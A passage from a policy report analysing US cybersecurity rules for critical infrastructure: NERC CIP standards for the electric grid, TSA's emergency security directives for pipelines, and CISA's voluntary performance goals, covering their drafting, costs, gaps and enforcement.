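Operators have a stronger case when they object to adding signatures or encryption to old systems. Richard Groome of the security company e2e-assure, quoted in Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026), agrees that many sites can't do this safely and recommends monitoring and layered controls until they buy new equipment. A speaker in the National Academies' *The Gates Are Open* (2024), the record of a workshop on federal buildings, said that dealing with a single flaw in an old system could take massive investment.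 Compensating controls are the sensible choice for sites like these.

The substitute can become permanent. A temporary firewall in front of an unsupported PLC may still be there ten years later, with rules that nobody remembers writing. The FBI and EPA advise owners to keep a rolling 12-month forecast of equipment that is about to lose its manufacturer's support, review it every quarter with purchasing staff, and set a firm removal date for any old device they keep behind a compensating control.

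## NERC CIP: enforceable standards for the electric grid

Like other infrastructure operators, owners of high-voltage grid equipment have old devices and few chances to take them offline, but the law does not let them postpone security work indefinitely. They must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, security rules that NERC writes and FERC approves. FERC approved the first eight in January 2008, so the grid has one of the longest records of mandatory security rules of any US sector.

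### How a standard becomes binding

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. NERC's reliability rules were voluntary at the time. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, allowing FERC to appoint one organisation to write and enforce mandatory reliability standards, and FERC chose NERC in 2006. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to deal with a particular problem, but it cannot write the text.

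A new standard starts with a request, which a NERC committee accepts and hands to a drafting team. The team publishes a draft for at least 45 days of comment, and the industry votes on it. Voters belong to segments, such as transmission owners, generators and small customers, and NERC weights the votes so that a large segment cannot simply outvote a small one. A draft needs two-thirds approval. If it fails, the team revises it for another vote. NERC's board then adopts the final version and asks FERC to approve it.

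Revising a standard can take years. In December 2022, after a rise in physical attacks on substations, FERC told NERC to review its physical security standard. According to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), the first draft of the revision won 11.67 percent approval in 2024. The next two won 47 and 57 percent, and the fourth won 79 percent in May 2026. FERC (2026) approved the revision that September, nearly four years after its order. Most of the voters are companies that will have to comply, so they have a reason to resist expensive rules. Their engineers also know the equipment and check whether the wording is workable.

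NERC delegates most of the enforcement to six regional bodies. Their auditors interview staff, inspect equipment and ask for records. When they find a violation, they can propose a penalty, which NERC and FERC can review. The law set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it to more than $1.5 million. FERC can also enforce the standards directly, and its staff have audited some companies every year since fiscal year 2016.

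### One substation under the rules

Suppose a utility owns a substation where three 345-kilovolt lines meet, each from a different substation. The site is part of the bulk electric system, which generally includes equipment operating at 100 kilovolts or higher. The owner first identifies the devices whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. These include the protective relays, which trip a circuit breaker when something goes wrong on a line. A relay stays on the list even if it has a spare, because redundancy doesn't count under the definition.

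The owner then rates the impact as high, medium or low. Only control centres can be rated high. Under the version of the rating standard, CIP-002, that FERC's auditors applied in 2025, a substation at 500 kilovolts or more is automatically medium. Between 200 and 499 kilovolts, the owner adds up points: 1,300 for each line of 300 kilovolts or more and 700 for each smaller one. A substation is medium if it connects to at least three others and scores more than 3,000. This one scores 3,900, so it is medium. A 230-kilovolt substation with four lines would score 2,800 and be low, unless it met another criterion, such as connecting a very large power plant.

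The medium rating brings duties that match the basic controls closely:

- **Inventory.** The owner records each device's operating system or firmware, software, open ports and patches, and updates the record when something changes. At least every 15 months it also checks for vulnerabilities, either on paper or with an active scan. The paper option suits old relays that a scan might freeze.
- **Segmentation.** The owner draws an "electronic security perimeter" around the networked devices. Outside traffic has to pass through a control point, such as a firewall, that blocks everything the owner has not justified in writing.
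- **Remote access.** Remote users reach the relays only through a jump host outside the perimeter, over an encrypted connection and with MFA.
- **Default passwords.** The owner changes them wherever the device allows it.

The remote access rule applies only if the substation has "external routable connectivity", meaning that someone outside the perimeter can reach its devices through a two-way connection that uses a protocol such as the Internet Protocol. A substation that communicates over an old serial line is exempt.

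Low-impact sites have much lighter duties, all in one standard, CIP-003. The table compares the two ratings for a substation with an ordinary network connection.

| Control | Medium-impact substation | Low-impact substation |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Detailed record for each device | List of sites, not devices |
| Segmentation | Documented perimeter | Only necessary traffic in and out |
| Remote access | MFA through a jump host | Owner can see and cut off vendors' connections; from July 2029, every user must log in |
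| Default passwords | Change where possible | No specific duty |
| Monitoring for intruders | Login records now; traffic inside the perimeter from October 2030 | Vendor traffic now; all traffic in and out from July 2029 |

### Stronger rules for low-impact sites

Most of the grid's computer systems are rated low impact, on the assumption that losing one of them would not matter much to the wider grid. But an attacker could hit many at once. NERC set up a team to study this risk, and its board accepted the team's report in November 2022.

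FERC had meanwhile been considering an earlier, narrower change, CIP-003-9, which it approved in March 2023. CIP-003-9 requires owners to know when vendors are connected to low-impact sites and to be able to cut them off, and it took effect on 1 April 2026. Also in March 2023, NERC began work on the report's broader recommendations, and it submitted the result, CIP-003-11, in December 2024. FERC proposed to approve CIP-003-11 in September 2025 and did so on 19 March 2026, in Order 918. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, but owners have until 1 July 2029 to comply, more than six and a half years after NERC's board accepted the report.

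*CIP low impact from the ground up* (Folkerth, 2026), a guide from one of the regional bodies, explains the three new controls. Owners must authenticate each remote user before the user can reach the network containing the low-impact equipment, so the login server must be on a separate network. They must protect passwords and other login details in transit to the site. They must also look for malicious traffic in both directions on all remote connections, whereas CIP-003-9 covers only vendors' connections. Folkerth notes that the standard does not define "user", so the term could include an automated system or an AI agent. The controls exempt time-sensitive messages between protection systems, which removes the objection that security checks would delay a relay.

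The standard does not require MFA, so a remote login protected only by a password could satisfy the authentication rule. An intruder with a stolen password, like the one at Colonial Pipeline, would get through. The detection rule could help the owner notice such an intruder, but a login with valid credentials can look like ordinary work. The standard also does not address default passwords on the equipment itself, which attackers exploited at the Polish substations.

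FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) records objections on other grounds from two members of the public. Tammer Haddad argued that detecting an intruder achieves little if the owner has no duty to respond, and asked for shared regional security centres to help small utilities. Michael Ravnitzky wanted response deadlines and mandatory segmentation to stop intruders moving from one system to another. FERC declined to add these, noting that owners of low-impact sites must already have an incident response plan and that NERC intended to write better guidance on such plans. This only partly answers Haddad, because a written plan is of little use to the many small utilities that have no one watching the alerts.

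### What the low-impact rules cost

FERC counted 1,673 US entities subject to the CIP standards in June 2025, and all of them must comply with CIP-003-11. It estimates that their paperwork will take 257,642 hours and cost $24,991,274 over the first three years. This is an average of 154 hours and $14,938 per entity, or just under $5,000 a year. About 90% of the hours are for documenting the three new controls.

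FERC estimates that each of 406 small entities will pay a one-time cost of about $19,000 to install the controls, on top of the paperwork, for a total of $33,938. For a utility with 12,000 customers, that is less than $3 per customer. FERC gives no installation estimate for the other 1,267 entities. If each spent only as much as a small entity, the whole industry would pay about $57 million, more than twice the cost of the paperwork alone.

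The $19,000 looks low for an owner with many sites. Spread over 40 substations, it comes to $475 each, which would hardly pay for a technician's visit, let alone a new firewall. FERC says the standard "requires minimal action", but NERC's *CIP-003-A Implementation Plan* (2023), written for an early draft, justified a three-year deadline by citing the need to hire and train staff, redesign networks, and buy and install equipment at every low-impact site. Owners can save money by routing all their sites' traffic through one central monitoring device, an arrangement Folkerth describes. That would make FERC's estimate more plausible for companies whose sites already connect to a control centre.

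### Watching inside the perimeter

Firewalls do little against an intruder who is already inside the network. In January 2023, FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on internal network security monitoring, which means watching traffic within a protected zone for signs of an attack. The resulting standard, CIP-015-1, covers high-impact systems and medium-impact systems with external routable connectivity. FERC approved it in June 2025 in Order 907.

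In the same order, FERC found that CIP-015-1 covered only equipment inside the perimeter, leaving out many of the firewalls, login gateways and door-badge systems that control access to it. An attacker who took over one of those could enter as a trusted user. The attackers at the Polish wind farms did something similar six months after the order. FERC gave NERC until 1 September 2026 to extend the standard.

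Some companies worried that they would have to monitor every device sharing a network with a firewall or badge reader. NERC asked FERC to clarify its order, and in August 2025 FERC limited the requirement to communication between the security devices themselves. The revised standard, CIP-015-2, won 84 percent approval on its first ballot and 87 percent on its last. FERC approved it on 10 August 2026, less than 14 months after ordering the change.

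The duties take effect much later. According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026), control centres must have the original monitoring in place by October 2028 and extend it to their access-control systems a year later. The example substation must monitor its own network from October 2030 and its firewall and login gateway from October 2031, almost nine years after FERC's first order. Low-impact sites are exempt. Dragos, which sells such monitoring, found it adequate in only 46 percent of the industrial sites it assessed. The figure is not specific to electric utilities, but it suggests that many owners will need most of the time allowed.

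### Virtual machines and equipment that cannot comply

Order 919, issued on the same day as Order 918, updates 11 CIP standards to allow for virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several virtual ones. The older standards are based on the assumption that each system occupies its own hardware behind a fixed perimeter, which is false when a control system shares a server with other software or moves between servers. The new versions define shared hardware and include it in the rules. NERC submitted them in July 2024. They take effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026), though owners may adopt them earlier.

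The order also changes the treatment of old equipment, which affects far more owners than virtualisation does. Since 2008, owners have been able to apply for an exception when a device could not meet certain requirements. The application had to explain the problem, propose compensating controls and include a plan for ending the exception. NERC proposed to drop the application and let owners decide, under the new wording "per system capability", that a device could not comply and choose substitute controls. Utilities supported this, saying that approvals delayed useful security work and that some devices, such as certain door-control panels, would never comply.

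FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) agrees that the old process for exceptions was too slow but rejects letting owners decide on them without oversight. FERC pointed out that regulators would learn of an exception only if an audit found it, and that the standards did not include the duty to use a substitute. It told NERC to set clear criteria, make owners report each exception and its substitute, and send FERC an annual summary. Owners will no longer need approval in advance. FERC's conditions also omit the old requirement for a plan to end each exception, so a temporary substitute could more easily become permanent. The first annual summary is not due until mid-2029.

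### Evidence that the standards work

FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) reports that most of the protections audit staff examined met the mandatory requirements, but some potential violations and security risks remained. FERC (2023) and FERC (2024) reported the same. These findings are encouraging but vague. FERC does not name the companies or publish the share of requirements they failed, and a few audits a year cannot represent 1,673 entities.

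One audited company had hired a contractor to keep its firewall rules up to date, but the contractor did not do it and nobody checked, so the firewall kept allowing connections the company did not need. Another company relied on a vendor to test its door-access system every two years, and the vendor missed the test. The standards hold the owner responsible in both cases, which gives grid companies a reason to supervise their contractors. Many of the water utilities attacked in July 2026 had no such reason.

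The largest publicly known CIP penalty is $10 million, which NERC announced in 2019 for 127 violations by a company it did not name. E&E News identified the company as Duke Energy, and the fine was less than 0.05 percent of Duke's annual revenue. A year earlier, Pacific Gas & Electric had paid $2.7 million after a contractor left data about the utility's equipment exposed online. In 2020 FERC and NERC stopped publishing individual CIP cases because the details could help attackers, so outsiders cannot tell which companies break the rules repeatedly or whether fines have become large enough to change their behaviour.

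No published study appears to compare security at utilities that CIP covers with security at those it does not. This comparison would be difficult because covered companies are generally larger and would probably have better security even without the standards. Comparing medium- and low-impact substations within the same company would be fairer, since they share staff and budgets. Regional auditors could do this because they visit both kinds. For now, the best argument for the standards is that they require controls similar to ones that work elsewhere, and that auditors check compliance.

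### Paperwork

Critics say that the standards reward good records more than good security, and auditors do ask for detailed records. Folkerth warns that an owner cannot justify an open port just by writing "Port 20000 is DNP3" (DNP3 is a common grid protocol). The owner must say what the connection is for. An owner also needs evidence for any date since the last audit, which for low-impact sites may be six years ago, so a printout of today's firewall settings is not enough.

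Some of this paperwork improves security. An engineer who has to explain every open port will find some that nobody needs, and a dated record shows whether a firewall was properly set all year or only during the audit. But the rules can also penalise a sensible control. In 2025, FERC's auditors found that a company using a cloud service to provide MFA for remote access could not show that it complied with the standards for staff and for system changes. Those standards predate cloud computing and require background checks and software records that cloud providers rarely supply.

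The auditors' concern was reasonable, because the company had no written agreement on who was responsible for security, and attackers could get in through an outside login service. But a company that reads this finding may decide it is safest to avoid cloud-based MFA, even where it would be better than the alternative. NERC is revising the standards to allow for cloud services. Owners can already do more than the rules require, and FERC offers incentive payments for some voluntary security spending.

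### Staying in a lower category

Sorting assets into categories gives owners a reason to keep theirs in a lower one. The first CIP standards let each owner decide which of its assets were critical. In 2009 NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, told the industry that only 29 percent of generation companies had reported having any critical assets. Later versions replaced the owners' judgement with fixed thresholds, such as the points system for substations.

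Owners can undercount the generation that determines a control centre's impact rating, by mistake or deliberately. A control centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation in one interconnection is medium impact. In 2025 FERC's auditors found owners that had left small generators on local networks out of the total. One operator had more than 500 such generators, totalling over 1,700 megavolt-amperes, a measure close to megawatts. FERC does not say that the owners did this on purpose. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026), the next round of audits found a related problem, with affiliates and vendors holding combined control of generation. In March 2026 FERC approved a clearer definition of a control centre.

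An owner can also take a medium-impact substation out of the rules on remote access and internal monitoring by keeping a serial line or replacing a two-way network connection with a one-way data diode. Critics see this as avoidance, but attackers on the internet then have a much harder time reaching the relays, so the substation may be safer as well as exempt from those rules. However, engineers who lose remote access may add an undocumented modem to get it back. Separate rules still cover a phone line or modem that gives access, but auditors can enforce them only if they find the connection.

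### Slow drafting

The dates above support the complaint that CIP moves slowly. If open-weight models match today's best AI models by mid-2027, attackers can use them about two years before owners must authenticate remote users at low-impact sites.

Drafting accounts for only part of the delay, and the compliance period is usually longer. NERC can write and pass a revision in about a year when FERC sets a deadline and the change is narrow, as it did with CIP-015-2. Folkerth thinks three years to comply could be tight for a medium or large company, because equipment can take a long time to arrive. Companies that own many substations also have to fit the work into planned outages. Regulators could set earlier dates for changes that need no new equipment, such as removing unnecessary firewall rules, because these constraints affect them less.

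NERC is trying to speed up the drafting of standards. In February 2026, its board accepted proposals to settle disagreements through comments first and hold ballots mainly to confirm the result. The board expects to vote on the necessary rule changes in spring 2027. NERC is also exploring AI tools that would write a first draft. These changes would not shorten the compliance period.

### Local networks outside the rules

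The largest gap comes from the law itself, because Section 215 excludes facilities used for local distribution, the lower-voltage lines that carry power from substations to homes. CIP applies to some distribution companies, but only for particular equipment that matters to the wider grid. A town utility that buys its power and delivers it over 12-kilovolt lines usually has no federal duty to use MFA or even to change a default password. Some members of Congress want to copy the NERC arrangement for water, but a water version would have to define the covered facilities differently, because water systems have no national grid to protect.

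Defenders of exempting local networks from CIP usually argue that a local failure stays local and that states can regulate their own utilities. The attack on the Polish wind and solar farms supports the first argument, since CERT Polska judged that losing all 30 would not have destabilised the national grid. But FERC justified strengthening the low-impact rules on the grounds that many small sites can matter when an attacker hits them together, and that reasoning applies equally to local networks. FERC's auditors already count generators on those networks when they rate a control centre, so CIP reaches some of this equipment indirectly.

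FERC and NERC can also change which facilities the standards cover, within the limits set by Congress. In April 2026 NERC proposed to register data centres and other computing sites that draw at least 20 megawatts at 60 kilovolts or more, because a sudden drop in their demand can disturb the grid. Security standards for them would come in a later phase. FERC and NERC cannot extend the standards to local distribution unless the law changes. For now, if a blackout leaves one town without heat for three days in January but the rest of the grid stays up, the utility may not have broken any federal security rule.

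## TSA directives: emergency orders for pipelines

Pipelines got binding security rules much faster than the grid did. TSA's first directive took effect three weeks after the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, because the law lets the agency issue emergency orders without the drafting, balloting and public comment that slow NERC's standards. TSA issued a more detailed directive in July 2021, but operators objected so strongly that the agency rewrote it within a year.

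### Voluntary guidelines until 2021

In 2007, Congress gave TSA the power to regulate pipeline security and told it to review the security plans of the 100 most critical operators and inspect their critical facilities. TSA relied on voluntary guidelines for the next 14 years, despite repeated calls for mandatory standards like NERC's, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*. The Congressional Research Service notes that TSA did not track which companies adopted the guidelines.

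GAO reviewed the voluntary programme in 2018 and found that at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had reported no critical facilities. That is hard to believe of systems ranked among the most critical in the country, and it resembles the early years of CIP, when owners decided which of their assets were critical. GAO also found that TSA's pipeline security branch had shrunk to one employee in 2014.

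### Two directives in two months

TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) took effect on 28 May 2021. It covered about 100 owners and operators, according to Nextgov's *TSA's New Cybersecurity Rules for Pipelines to Be Kept on Need-to-Know Basis* (2021). They had to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, name a coordinator who could be reached at any hour, and, within 30 days, compare their practices with TSA's recommendations and report the gaps. These requirements did not put any basic controls in place, but they gave the government a contact at each company and a list of its self-reported weaknesses.

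TSA announced a second directive on 20 July 2021. It would require operators to install specific protections against ransomware and other known threats, write a contingency and recovery plan, and review the design of their networks (TSA, *DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements*, 2021). TSA did not publish the text, but people who had seen it told a reporter that it required antivirus software, network segmentation, MFA and a change of all passwords, with deadlines of 60 to 365 days (*TSA issues second cybersecurity directive for pipeline companies*, preserved in BreachExchange).

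Pipeline companies could propose substitutes for required measures, but TSA would review these separately for each company and each stretch of pipeline. An operator that wanted to replace four measures on five stretches might have needed 20 decisions before it could be sure it was complying.

On 24 August 2021, several trade associations complained to TSA in a joint letter, published by the gas-processing association GPA Midstream (2021), that the agency had consulted them too little while writing the directive and that the deadlines were now close. They also praised the earlier voluntary approach for balancing security with reliability and safety, but GAO's findings make that praise hard to accept. Their complaint about consultation was stronger, because TSA had never tracked how pipelines were protected and so had little basis for choosing measures and deadlines that would suit all of them.

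### The 2022 rewrite

TSA (2022) announced a new version on 21 July 2022, describing it as performance-based and written with extensive help from the industry and CISA. The Record's *TSA unveils updated cybersecurity regulations of oil and gas pipelines* (2022) attributed the change to a backlash from companies, lawmakers and outside experts. According to The Record's *TSA renews guidelines for pipelines*, an agency official later wrote in a letter that operators' reaction had forced TSA to allow more flexibility.

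In 2021, TSA ordered pipeline operators to change all their passwords by a fixed date. An office could do this in a weekend, but pipelines also have passwords in controllers at remote pump and valve stations, and a crew could need months to visit them all.

Under the current wording, the operator writes its own schedule for resetting passwords. If some equipment cannot follow the schedule, the operator must document how it will protect that equipment instead and by when. The directive sets no separate requirement for default passwords, so the operator's schedule or substitute protections must cover them.

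The new wording also sets no maximum interval between password resets. An operator could propose resetting them every five years, and only a TSA reviewer could stop it. But an approved schedule is binding, and TSA can penalise the company for missing it. Each company therefore has its own specific duties, which it drafted and TSA accepted.

### How the directive works

TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024), which took effect in July 2024, is the fullest public account of the scheme. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) summarises version 02F, which replaced 02E on 3 May 2025 and keeps the same main duties.

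TSA decides which companies are covered and notifies each one. They operate natural gas pipelines, pipelines for hazardous liquids such as petrol, or liquefied natural gas facilities. TSA considers how much a system carries and how far other sectors depend on it, according to its *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D* (2024).

A designated company that pumps petrol and diesel to several cities, for example, must first identify its "critical cyber systems", meaning any office or plant system whose compromise could disrupt operations. The control servers and the PLCs at pump stations qualify. So would an office program that records which customer owns each batch of fuel, if the company would stop pumping without it. CIP generally excludes such office systems because it covers devices that could harm the grid within 15 minutes.

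TSA can add systems to the company's list. A company that thinks it has no critical systems must tell TSA within 60 days and may have to explain why, which makes a repeat of the 34 blank returns much less likely. The company still has some room to keep its list short, because it defines the "business critical functions" that an attack would have to disrupt.

Next, the company writes a cybersecurity implementation plan and submits it for approval. The plan must explain how the company will meet four sets of requirements.

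Segmentation must allow the plant to keep running if an intruder takes over the office network, and vice versa. The company must divide its systems into zones, describe how it blocks unauthorised traffic between them, and list every external connection to the plant. Making that list complete may require searching sites for forgotten equipment, such as a contractor's modem at a pump station. Of the four duties, segmentation most directly addresses the reason Colonial shut down its line.

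To control access, operators must use MFA or other controls that reduce the risk as much as MFA. They may leave MFA off the workstations in a pipeline control room, but they must state what protects those workstations instead. They must also limit shared accounts to cases where operations depend on them and make sure people who leave don't know the current password.

The company must monitor its systems continuously. It must block traffic to and from internet addresses it knows or suspects to be malicious, keep logs, and investigate any unusual communication between the plant and outside systems. It must also be able to isolate the control systems when an attack on the office network threatens them.

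The company ranks patches by risk and sets a timetable for each rank. Flaws that CISA lists as already exploited by attackers take priority. If a patch would severely disrupt operations, the company has to describe the substitute protection and say when it will be in place.

TSA does not separately require companies to keep an asset inventory, but it can demand one as a record, along with firewall rules, network diagrams, public internet addresses and up to 24 hours of captured network traffic. A company without an inventory would struggle to write the rest of the plan.

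Each year the company must submit an assessment plan for approval and a report on the previous year's results. It must test at least a third of its measures every year and all of them within three years, and review the design of its network every two years. Some tests must simulate an attack. If the company makes a lasting change to an approved measure, it has 50 days to ask TSA to amend the plan.

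The company remains solely responsible when it hires an outside security provider to do some of this work, but a contractor acting as its authorised representative can also be liable. This goes further than CIP, which makes the owner responsible for a contractor's lapse.

### Emergency powers and yearly renewal

TSA issues the directives under a provision for threats that require immediate action. This provision lets the agency act without public notice or comment, prior approval from the homeland security secretary, or any cost-benefit analysis that other laws would require. The main check is that an emergency directive lapses after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board, a panel of senior officials from several departments, ratifies it. The deputy head of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes TSA, chairs the board. The board ratified the first directive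 on 3 July 2021, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021).

Hunton Andrews Kurth reads the law as not limiting a directive to one year once the board has ratified it. TSA writes an expiry date into each version, usually a year ahead, and can change the requirements each time it renews a directive. SecurityWeek reported that the 2023 version added a requirement to test at least two objectives of the incident response plan every year. Jason Christopher, then at Dragos, welcomed that version because companies could fit the new measures into their existing plans.

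The drawback is that a company replacing its control network over five years knows what TSA will require for only the first year. The justification for emergency orders also weakens with each renewal, because TSA has had ample time for ordinary rulemaking in the more than five years since the Colonial Pipeline attack.

### The proposed permanent rule

TSA started that process with a call for comments in 2022 and published a draft rule, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, on 7 November 2024. It would turn the directives' main duties into a regulation with no expiry date and extend similar duties to other kinds of transport. The draft would cover about 293 companies, which the Congressional Research Service lists as 115 pipeline systems and facilities, 73 freight railways, 34 public transport and passenger rail operators, and 71 bus companies. The bus companies would mainly have to report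 incidents. The other 222 would need a full cybersecurity programme with a plan approved by TSA.

Covered pipeline companies would newly have to evaluate security across the whole company every year against a target based on NIST's cybersecurity framework, name an accountable executive, and use independent assessors. Every company with a full programme would need an incident response plan, even if it had no critical cyber systems. Hogan Lovells' *TSA rule would require cyber risk management* adds that companies would need corrective action plans for the weaknesses they find. TSA also asked whether it should require new software to meet CISA's principles for secure design, and whether it should vet executives and frontline pipeline staff.

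The estimated cost is $2.14 billion over ten years for all the covered industries. If the bus companies' share is negligible, that averages about $960,000 a year for each of the other 222 operators. Costs differ greatly between a long fuel pipeline and a small commuter railway, and designated pipelines already do much of the required work.

Public comments closed on 5 February 2025, and the rule was still not final in June 2026. The White House normally reviews rules of this size before an agency publishes them. Its list of pending reviews on 22 October 2026, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, included CISA's overdue rule on incident reporting, received on 1 October, but nothing from TSA. A final pipeline rule before the end of 2026 is therefore very unlikely. The Congressional Research Service warned that the Trump administration's orders to reduce regulation could delay and narrow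 the rule.

The directives remain the basis of TSA's oversight. In January 2026 the agency sought comments on continuing to collect the companies' plans and reports, so it evidently expected the scheme to last. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026) summarises TSA's estimate of 80,231 hours of paperwork a year across 100 companies. That is about 800 hours each, or nearly two-fifths of one full-time job. At the roughly $97 an hour that FERC assumed for grid paperwork, this would cost each company about $78,000 a year.

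### What is known about compliance

TSA said in July 2024 that every operator it had designated had an approved implementation plan. This is an achievement for an agency that, before 2021, had no record of who followed its guidelines. But a company with an approved plan can still be years away from carrying it out, because each plan includes its own timetable.

The yearly assessment reports should show how many companies have finished, but TSA treats them as sensitive security information, so outsiders cannot see them. The directive allows DHS to use the data in anonymised form, so TSA could publish, for example, the share of designated companies with MFA on every remote connection. That would be better evidence of adoption than the surveys researchers now depend on.

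DHS's inspector general examined the 2021 directives and in 2023 urged TSA to improve how it tracked and followed up on companies' compliance. The inspector general also urged TSA to complete a permanent rule, a recommendation that is still open. GAO has looked mostly at the effect on companies. *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) is part of a GAO series on federal security rules, and the series' reports of July 2025 and March 2026 summarised the industry's views. These reports are useful for understanding cost and duplication but cannot show whether pipelines are now harder to hack.

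### What operators and critics object to

Since the rewrite, operators have complained more about overlap with other rules than about the directives' wording. A pipeline terminal on a dock could have to report one cyber intrusion under three regimes. The Coast Guard requires a report without delay to the National Response Center, which takes emergency reports for the whole government. TSA's proposed rule would allow 24 hours to report to CISA, and CISA's own proposed rule would allow 72. Reporting three times is a small burden compared with the damage from a serious attack, but staff would be filling in the forms when they most need to be containing it. TSA asked for ideas on reducing the overlap for dockside pipelines.

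Critics fairly objected to the secrecy of the July 2021 directive, because outside engineers could not read it and so could not check it. TSA has published later versions, but the companies' plans remain secret, and under a performance-based rule those plans contain the actual measures. The public can learn that a pipeline company must control access, but not whether it uses multifactor authentication.

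Operators, by contrast, worry about how the government handles their sensitive information. Livesay (2024), in *TSA official*, reported that this concern played a key role in shaping what the proposed rule would make them submit. The concern is reasonable, because a hundred detailed descriptions of pipeline defences in one agency's files would be valuable to an attacker. Publishing combined results would help outsiders judge the scheme without exposing any single plan.

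Staffing matters more under this design than under CIP, because TSA has to judge whether each company's measures are adequate as well as check that they are in place. It receives about 200 assessment plans and reports a year from a hundred companies, and also handles amendments and inspections. The proposed rule would more than double the number of companies with full programmes. TSA must do this alongside its work on airports, railways and roads. In written testimony to the House in November 2024, TSA (2024) called its success "highly dependent" on close collaboration with the industry and its other partners. A reviewer who has too little time and needs the company's goodwill may accept a weak plan.

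The directives also cover only the systems whose loss TSA thinks would matter most nationally, so a smaller company that brings fuel to one region is unlikely to be covered. The proposed rule would barely change this, because it would cover 115 pipeline systems and facilities, compared with about 100 companies today. This limit lets TSA's small staff concentrate on the pipelines where a shutdown would do the most harm. But an attacker with automated tools can target many small operators at once, as the July 2026 water attacks showed, and TSA has no approved plan from most of them.

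## CISA performance goals: a voluntary baseline

In July 2021, eight days after TSA announced its second pipeline directive, President Biden chose a voluntary approach for the rest of the country's infrastructure. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Improving Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure Control Systems* (2021) required the Department of Homeland Security to write baseline security goals for every sector. The memorandum gave the department no new power over private owners, but allowed it to study whether new legal powers would help.

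The final goals for control systems were due within a year, and CISA published the first full set in October 2022, about three months late. Fifteen months is fast compared with the years a NERC standard can take, but CISA did not need an industry vote to approve its goals.

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, wrote in the introduction to the first version that small hospitals and utilities kept asking how to make progress with little money and few experts. NIST already had a comprehensive framework, but small organisations struggled to see where to start. CISA therefore picked practices that counter common attacks, are easy to define and are affordable for small organisations. It left out "zero trust", the strict checking of every user and device, as too vague and burdensome.

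### How a goal is written

Version 2.0, from December 2025, has 34 goals in six groups. Each goal lists an outcome, the risk it reduces, the equipment it covers and a recommended action, which CISA describes as an example of how to reach the outcome. CISA also rates each goal for cost, impact and ease.

The goal on MFA, for instance, covers every remotely accessible plant account, including those of vendors and maintenance contractors. Where MFA is not available, CISA tells owners to remove the remote access, add segmentation and take more care with passwords. The inventory goal is much looser because CISA sets no interval for updates. Owners should keep a "regularly updated" list of their assets and update the entries for critical assets more often.

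| Goal | Recommended action for plant equipment | Cost | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default passwords | Change them on old and new devices, or use a substitute and watch the logins | Low | Simple |
| Asset inventory | Keep a regularly updated list | Low | Moderate |
| MFA | Use it on everything reachable remotely | Moderate | Moderate |
| Internet-facing devices | Have as few as possible, and patch, protect or remove them | Moderate | Complex |
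| Network segmentation | Put boundaries between networks, with physical separation where it applies | High | Complex |

The segmentation goal describes routers that create boundaries and restrict traffic between segments, but it does not specify how strict the restriction must be. An owner could put one permissive router between the office and plant networks and count the goal as met. The stricter instruction, to permit only necessary traffic, appears under the goal on internet-facing devices, where an owner working on segmentation might not look.

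The ratings are of limited use. CISA rates 30 of the 34 goals as high impact, which gives an owner little help in choosing between them. "Low" cost means less than 5 percent of the organisation's yearly security budget, so a town with no security budget cannot use the cost scale. CISA also warns that the ratings apply mainly to IT. A "complex" goal takes about a year or longer, and CISA puts the goal for internet-facing devices in that category, although a water utility can unplug an unused modem in minutes.

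### What version 2.0 changed

CISA first revised the goals in March 2023. It renumbered them, added one on recovery planning and aligned the MFA goal with its advice on phishing-resistant methods, according to the FAQ for CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*. In 2022 it had planned to update the goals every 6 to 12 months. The next revision came nearly three years later, and CISA now aims for one every 24 to 36 months.

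CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025) adds a group of goals for leadership, called "Govern", in which CISA asks managers to assign responsibility for security and review their policies at least once a year. CISA also merged the goals that applied only to OT with the general ones, so that a small organisation has one list to follow.

Merging them leaves gaps in the guidance on OT. The combined goal on internet-facing devices has no separate instruction for OT, the equipment that attackers reached over the internet in July 2026. The combined goal on responsibilities recommends that IT and OT teams work together but does not recommend making one named person accountable for OT.

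In 2022 CISA accepted that changing default passwords was much more work on existing plant equipment than on new devices, and concentrated on the new ones. It now tells owners to change them on existing devices too. This is a clear improvement, because the Unitronics and Polish attackers got in through default passwords on equipment already in service.

Four goals are new. They cover limiting each account to the access it needs, keeping the security programme up to date, communicating during an incident, and managing risk from managed service providers, which are companies that run a customer's systems remotely. The last is the most relevant to small utilities. Under that goal, owners should understand what their provider does, close any security gaps the contract leaves, and have the contract state how and when the provider will report an incident. This would help a town whose integrator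 installed an exposed modem, but only if someone in the town knows enough to ask about it. A related goal on suppliers covers notice of incidents and flaws, but not how secure the equipment must be on delivery.

### Free scanning and the adoption report

CISA offers free vulnerability scanning to any infrastructure owner. The owner enrols and lists its public internet addresses, and CISA checks them from outside and reports the flaws and exposed services it finds. The scanning is automated, so it costs CISA little per owner. It misses any cellular modem whose address the owner doesn't know or never listed.

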